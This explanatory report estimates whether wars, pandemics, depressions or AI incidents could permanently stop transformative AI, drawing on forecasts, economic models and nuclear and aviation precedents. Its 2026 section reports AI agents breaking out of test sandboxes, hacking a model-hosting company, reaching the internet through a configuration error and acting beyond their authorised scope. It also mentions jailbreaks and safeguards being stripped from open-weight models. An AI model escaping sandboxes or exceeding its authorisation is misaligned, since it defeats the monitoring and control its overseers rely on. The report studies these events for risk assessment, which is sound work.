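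Gan does the same accounting for attempts to slow AI down. Slower development adds months of state risk and faster development removes them, but neither changes step risk. A forecaster who expects transformative AI early should greatly reduce the derailment estimates for ordinary dangers, but reduce them much less for dangers that the approach of transformative AI creates.

### Delay is not prevention

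Most disasters that delay transformative AI past 2043 would leave time to recover before 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the same ten conditions to both years and estimated a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

| Condition | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 85% |
| AI systems learn tasks faster than humans do | No longer necessary |
| The equivalent of one human worker costs less than $25 an hour to run | 75% |
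| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 90% |
| Early AGIs do not delay progress | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 95% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 98% |

On these figures, war, pandemics and depression would together keep transformative AGI from arriving by 2100 in about 16% of the futures that would otherwise reach it by then, compared with 40% for 2043. Without the three disasters, the overall estimate for 2100 would rise only from 41% to 49%. Doubts about the technology lower the estimate much more, since the technical conditions alone bring it down to 57%.

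The fall from 40% to 16% is large because more disasters can happen in a longer period. If severe war kept its 40% chance per twenty years, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be about 86%. A 10% chance of derailment then implies that roughly one severe war in nine would prevent transformative AGI for the rest of the century, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected three in four to delay it past 2043. The fraction would be nearer one in six if transformative AGI usually arrived by the early 2060s, since later wars would come after it had been built.

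They argue that a disaster could halt AI development for decades without preventing transformative AGI by 2100, because people could invent AGI in 2060 or even 2070 and still train it for nearly every relevant task by then. But they call the 2100 figures a reasonable guess and offer no separate evidence for each disaster. The figures also cover disasters in which AI played no part, and wars in the 2090s that delay transformative AGI only until 2110. On their assumptions, the chance that AI-assisted disasters would permanently stop transformative AGI must therefore be below 16%, and perhaps far below.

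### What people would have to lose for good

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that, over a century, a disaster matters only if it leaves people durably unable to produce transformative AGI or no longer interested in it. Whether people lose interest depends largely on how they react politically. They would become durably unable to produce it only if things that are hard to replace were lost in every country that has them.

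Chip factories are the most vulnerable. An invasion of Taiwan could close TSMC's plants there for years, but the chip designs, the demand for chips and TSMC's plants abroad, such as the one in Arizona, would remain.

Data centres outside the war zone would keep running their existing chips. Gan cites a 2022 study which found that the computing power used to train machine-learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Five years without that growth would leave developers with about a thousandth of the computing power they had expected. This would be a severe delay, but they would still have as much computing power as before the disaster.

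Skilled people may be harder to replace than buildings. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research rather than access to materials. Some of the skill needed is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and seldom write it down. Chip-making seems similar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that workers unfamiliar with TSMC's processes could run its plants profitably.

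A pandemic that killed one person in eight at random would rarely wipe out a skill that several people share. If only three people had a skill, the chance that all three would die would be about one in five hundred. A long interruption in production is the greater danger. If no advanced factory ran for thirty years, the surviving engineers would grow old without training successors, and a later generation would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

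Published methods would be very hard to destroy, because papers, textbooks and software sit on computers all over the world. Copies of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would also survive, at least for models whose makers have released them. As Growiec and Prettner note, people can copy digital code perfectly and at no cost. The weights would be useless without chips to run them, but running an existing model takes much less computing power than training one.

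A disaster in one country would not stop its competitors from developing AI. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On that estimate, even the loss of every leading laboratory in one country would delay transformative AI by only about a year, provided that the rival still had chips and was not fighting in the same war. Stopping it permanently would probably require damage to every technologically advanced country that lasted at least a working lifetime.

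People can also fail to resume a project even when they have lost nothing essential to it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the short, mild recession of 1969 may have delayed interplanetary travel by decades by affecting how much Congress gave to successors of the Apollo programme. AI funding is more secure than space funding because AI earns money long before it becomes transformative, and many companies and governments pay for it. But a deep depression could deprive those companies of customers and those governments of tax revenue at the same time.

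Recovery also carries dangers. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. If this happened enough times, a catastrophe from which nobody recovers would become almost inevitable.

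The effect of repeated attempts depends on how dangerous each one is. Suppose every attempt to reach transformative AI carries a 30% chance of a disaster that sets it back, and one in ten of those disasters ends AI development for good. The chance of a permanent stop is then 3% on the first attempt and about 4% over all attempts. If disasters struck 70% of attempts, the figures would be 7% and 19%. Survivors might also start the next attempt in a worse position, because copies of the weak AI that helped cause the disaster would remain after the factories needed to build better defences were gone.

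### Covid-19 as a test

Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet some of the best-known advances in AI came during the pandemic. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had its breakthrough in 2020.

AI research was well placed to continue during the COVID-19 pandemic because researchers could do most of the work on computers at home, and the technology for remote meetings already existed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that the business case for videoconferencing was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, but it took the pandemic to make companies reconsider how they worked.

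The Covid-19 pandemic also did not absorb most of the world's scientific effort. Clancy cites research which found that about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were about Covid-19. That is a very large share for one disease, but a disaster can attract this much talent and money while most research continues in other fields.

The test covers only a disaster much smaller than one that could stop transformative AI being built. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the 1918 influenza killed about 1% of humanity, roughly ten times Covid-19's toll when they wrote. LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, so about a hundred times Covid-19's toll. Covid-19 also killed mainly older people. A disease that killed engineers, power-station workers and lorry drivers at the same rate as pensioners would damage industry far more per death.

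The pandemic is strong evidence that AI research can continue through millions of deaths, and some evidence that it could survive a disease several times worse. It doesn't show what would happen if a tenth of the workforce died within a few years, or if survivors refused to enter factories for months.

### Protection and the risk of waiting

Weaker AI could make the years before transformative AI safer by helping scientists detect new diseases, design vaccines and find software flaws before criminals do. Transformative AI could do much more. Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence (one whose aims match human interests) could counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid war. However, transformative AI cannot prevent disasters that happen before it is built. Its potential benefits give people a reason to want it sooner, but no direct reason to expect it to arrive.

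McAleese tried to estimate the state risk of waiting for superintelligence, meaning the danger that builds up the longer people wait. He used Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in a century at about one in a thousand each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about one in ten thousand each for natural pandemics and all other natural dangers. Together these risks come to roughly 0.003% a year.

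McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and supposed that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. State risk, the risk added by waiting, would take a thousand years to reach 3%. A year's delay would then remove about three hundred times as much risk as it added.

Other new technologies make delay riskier. Ord put the risk this century at one in thirty each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, and one in fifty for other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese treats them as step risks, which come when each technology arrives. If the 8% built up evenly over the century instead, a year's delay would add about 0.08 percentage points, only a twelfth of the risk McAleese thinks a year of safety research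 would remove.

The low figure for state risk may give only weak support to the view that transformative AI would arrive anyway, because Ord's figures count only catastrophes that destroy humanity or its prospects. A war that ruined the chip industry for fifty years might not be counted, so the chance of an interruption could be far higher than 0.003% a year. McAleese also calls his own 50% and one-point figures very uncertain.

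He then considers a case for hurrying. If superintelligence came before engineered pathogens or advanced nanotechnology, it could help people manage them, and people would face one dangerous transition instead of several. His main objection is that hurrying leaves less time for safety research. The strategy also works only if superintelligence arrives before the other dangerous technologies. If weaker AI speeds up biology as well, the pathogens may come first however fast AI develops.

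### Three models of faster progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how faster progress can lower total risk even when it raises the risk in each year. In their simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, and the chance that civilisation survives is

S = e^(−∫δ dt).

The integral adds up the hazard over all future time. Each level of technology contributes its hazard divided by the speed at which the world moves past it. If the world spends twenty years at a level with a 2% yearly hazard, it has about a 67% chance of surviving them. At twice the speed, it spends ten years there, and the chance rises to 82%.

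The result rests on several assumptions. The hazard must eventually fall towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Progress must speed up equally in every technology that affects risk. The world must pass through each level of technology only once, with no shock severe enough to set technology back, so the model leaves out the disasters that would delay AI. The danger must also come from time spent at each level of technology. If it comes from each new experiment instead, as in Russian roulette, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and stopping them lowers it.

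In a fuller version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a government choose how much consumption to give up for safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the government spends more on safety and the hazard rises and then falls. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version, objected that countries that fear conquest by a rival may pay for dangerous weapons however rich they are. The objection is strong for AI because rivalry between states is one of the main sources of danger. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

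Clancy studied academic science and a single danger, the ability of terrorists or states to engineer deadly viruses. He calls the years after that ability becomes available the "time of perils". In his main model, the perils end only when something outside academic science, such as transformative AI, changes the world. Faster science therefore starts the perils sooner but does not end them sooner. A programme that sped science up by a year would have to lower the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to make up for the extra year of danger. By comparison, a year of science typically lowers ordinary mortality by about 0.26%.

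Clancy also considers a version in which science brings forward both the start of the dangerous period and the defences that end it, so that faster science shortens the period. AI progress fits this version better than academic science does, since it might both help people make the weapons and produce the system that protects against them. Faster AI progress would shorten the dangerous period only if it brought the end forward by more than the start.

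Bostrom instead asks when people alive today should want superintelligence for their own sake. In his simplest calculation, they live another forty years on average without it and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch, since advanced medicine could keep death rates at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. When he assumes that safety improves with time, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

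The forty-year figure reflects ageing and ordinary illness, so those causes of death affect the result far more than war or engineered disease do. Bostrom also treats greater danger as a higher death rate, not as a chance that superintelligence becomes impossible to build. If death rates doubled once AGI became available, the best pause would be only modestly shorter.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not argue that caring only about existing people is the correct stance. His model explains why some people might accept high risk to get superintelligence soon, but it provides little evidence about whether a disaster would come first.

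### Defences that arrive after the danger

Weaker AI may help attackers before it helps defenders. Clancy describes a philanthropist whose grants speed up science, bringing forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons. The weapons arrive years before any defence that AI might eventually have provided, because the grants did not bring that defence forward too.

Bostrom expects a similar gap as AGI approaches. Specialised AI systems could control swarms of drones, spread the ability to make new bioweapons or raise the stakes between states enough to trigger a major war. New medicines, by contrast, have to go through clinical trials and reach billions of people. He thinks that if death rates changed sharply around that time, they would more likely rise than fall.

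Defence is often slower than attack because it has to work almost everywhere. A software fix protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't. AI can shorten the search for a vaccine or a software flaw, but it does less to speed up trials, manufacturing and installation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of defences that fail to keep up with technology. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k and raises the hazard in proportion, while safety measures reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)^2, however fast technology grows. The hazard at time t is therefore (1 + t)^(k − 2). If k is below 1, total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. Speeding up technology until k is above 1 makes total risk infinite, so the chance of survival falls to zero. Treaties, trained health workers and factory inspections may well behave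 like these safety measures, since none of them automatically improves when AI does.

Covid-19 gives some reason for optimism about the gap. Vaccines were available on a large scale in late 2020, within a year of the virus's discovery, and Clancy cites a study which found that researchers ran many more clinical trials than expected for a threat of that size. He thinks survivors of a first engineered pandemic would respond with similar speed. But the first one may be the worst, because nobody has yet prepared for it, and protection that begins afterwards can't stop it from interrupting AI development.

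Forecasts collected in 2022 follow the same pattern. Clancy used them to estimate the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, in futures without transformative AI.

| Period | Superforecasters | Subject specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.41% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.13% |

Both groups expected the danger to rise and later fall, though superforecasters expected only a slight fall. Clancy doesn't know how much of that fall they attributed to better defences. They expected the danger to peak between 2030 and 2050, a period that includes most of the dates forecasters now give for the arrival of transformative AI, so much of the expected protection could come too late to affect whether anyone builds it.

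The protection argument and the short-window argument therefore cannot both apply fully to the same future. If transformative AI arrives by 2032, there are few years in which a disaster could happen, but defences will be weak during them. If it arrives in 2070, vaccines and detection may have caught up with the new weapons, but the world will have been exposed for decades.

Governments could narrow the gap by speeding up defences and holding back the most dangerous research. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann expected any separation of useful and harmful techniques to break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even several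 years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

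## The view that the reaction to a disaster would do the stopping

A disaster that killed a few hundred people might destroy the willingness to build transformative AI, even if every data centre stayed intact. It could frighten voters, drive investors away, bring ruinous lawsuits and lead governments to ban further work. Only an enormous disaster could destroy the means to build the technology, because factories, skills and published methods exist in many countries.

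Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in early 2026 that intense commercial pressure could lead to a major AI disaster and derail the industry's future (RNZ, 2026). He compared such a disaster to that of the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people and ending passenger travel by airship. He argued that companies are so desperate to win customers that they release products before anyone fully understands what the products can do or how they fail. AInauten's *Race for AI is making Hindenburg-style disaster 'a real risk'* gives two of his examples of a possible disaster, a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI hack.

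For such an event to stop AI development, people would have to blame AI in general rather than one company's cars. flyingpenguin doubts that they would react at all, and argues in *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* that the AI disasters Wooldridge treats as a future risk are already happening. But people often tolerate a steady stream of harm and react strongly to a single spectacular event. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year with little outcry, while one airliner crash can ground a fleet.

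### Reactors, airships and jets

Governments reacted very differently to two famous nuclear power accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It killed nobody at the time, but for about three decades afterward American utilities ordered no reactor that they went on to finish.

Reactor orders had started to decline before the accident at Three Mile Island, though. They peaked in the early 1970s and then collapsed as demand for electricity grew more slowly and building costs and interest rates rose. Utilities eventually cancelled nearly every reactor they had ordered after 1974. The accident did lead to stricter safety requirements.

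Utilities still finished dozens of reactors that were already under construction, and American nuclear plants generated about three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1980. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019. In 2024 its owner announced a plan to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres.

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 was far worse. It killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months and spread fallout across Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. It went on importing electricity from France, which kept building reactors. The Soviet Union kept the other reactors at Chernobyl running, and the last one didn't close until 2000. China connected its first reactor to the grid in 1991 and now has more than fifty. Worldwide, construction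 starts fell from several dozen reactors a year in the mid-1970s to a handful a year in the 1990s. Even Italy's ban may not be permanent, since its government began preparing a law in 2025 to bring reactors back.

Jet travel recovered much faster. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Britain grounded the fleet. Investigators repeatedly pressurized a fuselage in a water tank until the metal tore, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the cabin. A redesigned Comet carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1958, and jets soon took over long-distance travel. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American regulators grounded the plane for about twenty months, Boeing changed the software that had pushed the nose down, and airlines went back to flying it.

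The number of deaths doesn't explain which technologies recovered. The 737 MAX killed almost ten times as many people as the *Hindenburg*, and Three Mile Island killed nobody. It seems to matter more whether customers have an alternative. Airship passengers could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane, and utilities could burn coal or gas, but airlines had nothing to replace jets. Investigators could also show the public why the Comet had failed, so people could blame its design rather than flying. Many people who feared radiation after Chernobyl presumably cared little which part of the reactor was at fault.

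AI is like jets in that demand is growing fast and customers have no obvious substitute, but it is more like reactors when it comes to finding the fault. Engineers can repair a leaky test environment, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody chose individually. If a model did something terrible and its makers couldn't explain why, people might reasonably suspect every other model too.

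### How companies reacted in 2026

In 2026 AI companies halted some of their work after several alarming incidents, though none was a disaster on the scale Wooldridge had in mind. OpenAI disclosed the first pause in August, a few weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level for cyberattacks under the company's own rules.

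OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

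The safeguards OpenAI added may slow it more than the pause did. It now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The stricter rules after Three Mile Island also imposed a lasting cost, but reactor builders were losing orders, whereas OpenAI's sales are growing.

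Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause. After its own models took unauthorised actions, it stopped training in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where it runs models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that some high-risk environments were still waiting for review or better monitoring.

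OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered training of its most capable models and lasted eleven days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* reports that OpenAI expected it might have to pause again.

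Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes, a test similar to the one investigators gave the Comet airliner in a water tank. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. The exercise tested the sandbox, so it couldn't show why a model had tried to leave.

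OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Shelving a release delays one product, but OpenAI could still use what it learned from GPT-6.1 Astra to build another.

### How governments reacted

The US government intervened before any of these pauses. On 12 June it told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and officials were worried about a jailbreak that would let people get round those safeguards and use the model's hacking skills. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than separate customers by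 nationality, and kept its other models running. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government lifted the controls eighteen days later. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5, and that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. The directive shows that a government can switch off a model within days if it believes the model is dangerous, but the directive didn't stop Anthropic from training new models.

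In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. Two days later President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to competition with China and thinks major safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident.

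On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (Townhall, 2026) reports that the developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The column praises the accord partly because it avoids a complete halt while China continues. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. The accord may make development safer, but gives the government no new power to stop it.

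### What LEAP's forecasters expect

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the directive, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about government restrictions on the first public release of an AI system. The median forecast among both experts and superforecasters was a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Panellists who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

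Events since the survey support both groups. The June directive did not meet the question's criteria, because Anthropic had already released the models. The limits on GPT-5.6 came closer to meeting them because they applied before the public release, although Gold describes a request rather than an order. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument that companies will act before governments have to.

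Some panellists expected "warning events", such as small disasters, to lead to protective laws before AI could cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a small disaster would delay transformative AI, but it might also prevent a much larger disaster that could have stopped transformative AI permanently.

The warning might come too late to stop transformative AI. Experts gave the major harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. If it does happen, they think there is a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031. On those figures, a forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2032 should expect it to arrive before any warning event of that size.

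### Since October

The autumn halts did not keep new models off the market for long. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough by January. Freedom Bunker adds that no incident triggered the delay, and that Anthropic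 also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

If a company slows down without an accident, that is some evidence against the idea that only a disaster could make a company slow down, but it is not evidence that the company wants to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are so great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

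Investors did not pull out either. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public earlier in November, and they rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors might react differently to deaths than to a planned delay, but they bought the shares even though the year's hacking incidents had given them reason to worry.

The political pressure has grown since the summer. In the November elections, voters passed more than forty ballot measures to restrict data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

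Congress would still need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override Trump's veto. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. He thinks that would be hard at today's level of concern. A disaster that killed several hundred Americans could change that quickly.

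Several proposals would give the government power to act before or after such a disaster. Amodei wants Congress to let authorities block the training or release of models that pose unacceptable risks, and to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* discusses a draft bill from Anthropic that counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A single airliner crash could exceed this threshold. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, wants clear thresholds and court review so that officials can't use a safety law to punish companies they dislike.

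A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Even this might allow transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, which need not surpass human abilities.

### Rivalry and the length of a halt

Each halt in 2026 was short, and none covered the whole industry. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the directive on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Halts like these have a negligible effect on whether anyone ever builds transformative AI, unless they become much longer or more frequent.

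Competition is one reason the pauses stayed short. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence pushes other companies to race too.

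The pressure may be even stronger between countries. Trump has said that people who want to slow AI are trying to halt American progress because the US is ahead of China. He and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI risks, but that is far short of agreeing to stop. Chernobyl suggests that frightened countries would react separately, since Italy gave up its reactors while France and China carried on. A country that gave up AI while its rival carried on would probably feel much less safe than Italy did.

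A large enough disaster could lead rivals to cooperate. If an AI system nearly started a nuclear war between two countries, for example, both governments might decide that the technology threatened them more than the other side did. They would then have a reason to agree on limits and check each other's compliance. No incident so far has come close to that, so the behaviour of companies and governments in 2026 is weak evidence about how they would respond to such a disaster.

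A worldwide ban would also have to last to stop transformative AI. Suppose that after a disaster three powers could each build it, and each had a 50% chance of banning it. If they decided independently, all three would ban it about one time in eight. If each ban then had a 20% chance of repeal in any decade, all three would last fifty years about 3.5% of the time, so the overall chance of a fifty-year stop would be about 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise cut their estimate of derailment by regulation from 30% for 2043 to 10% for 2100. A treaty could make a lasting stop much more likely, because the powers would act together and each would have less reason to fear that the others were cheating.

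A ban on new training runs would also leave already published models in circulation. A long pause after one disaster would therefore extend the dangerous period, and might allow a second, worse disaster before development resumed.

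## How much AI raises the risk of a human-caused epidemic

Several research groups have estimated how much AI raises the chance that people start an epidemic. Most of their figures are for outbreaks that kill at least 10,000 or 100,000 people. Covid-19 killed far more than that without stopping AI research, so these figures don't measure how much AI raises the chance of an epidemic severe enough to stop transformative AI being built.

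### The 2025 forecasts

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They first estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios, in each of which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had reached a particular capability by early 2026.

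The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. In several of the scenarios the figure rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers. In one of the 1.5% scenarios, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

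Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. According to the paper, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The institute thinks that models have probably also met a second condition, which is giving strong answers to long questions about biological risk.

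The risk has not necessarily been 1.5% a year since then, because the forecasters were estimating how much danger they would infer from the test result, not how much it causes. Those who thought the result was at least five years away probably expected AI to be far more useful in real laboratories by the time a model achieved it. If a model can pass the test without being much use in a laboratory, the result is weaker evidence of danger than they supposed.

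The survey also asked about safeguards in a different scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if governments and companies adopted two kinds of safeguard. The first is to keep frontier models closed, so that the public can't download their weights, and protect them against jailbreaks. The second is for sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material in the major economies to screen their customers and orders.

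The first precaution already looks unachievable. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several models that anyone can download. They found that the models' capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Developers can't enforce safety controls on a model after they publish its weights. The second precaution is further along, at least in the United States. Homeland Security Newswire lists a report in *Science* that biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise" to new rules there for ordering synthetic DNA. The scenario assumed much more than screening in one country, so 0.4% is probably too low for a world in which AI had given half of non-experts this ability.

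### Righetti's model

A survey like this gives a number but not the reasoning that connects a laboratory skill to an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to set out that reasoning as a calculation. His model covers only "lone-wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group releases a virus, and excludes state programmes and laboratory accidents. He counted an outbreak as an epidemic if it killed at least 10,000 people.

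He divides potential attackers into three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science and technical subjects, and 200 million others. For each group he estimates the share who could make a virus in a laboratory (L), the share who would also get past obstacles such as the police (O), and the share who would try in a given year (R). If N is the size of the group and E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, the annual chance of an epidemic is roughly

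P ≈ E × Σ (N × L × O × R),

where the sum runs over the three groups. Righetti puts E at about 20%. He ran the calculation 100,000 times with values drawn from a range for each quantity, so his results differ somewhat from what the central values would give.

He estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today, and that the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. He then supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months, and helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges would rate as satisfactory. The number of capable people would then rise elevenfold, to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, to 1.0%.

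The risk rises less than the number of capable people because most of the people AI makes capable are graduates without specialist training, who Righetti thinks are less likely than biologists to try. He doubles the graduates' rate because he thinks people are more tempted by a project that might work, but still expects only about 0.06 attempts a year per million capable graduates, compared with 0.3 per million capable biologists.

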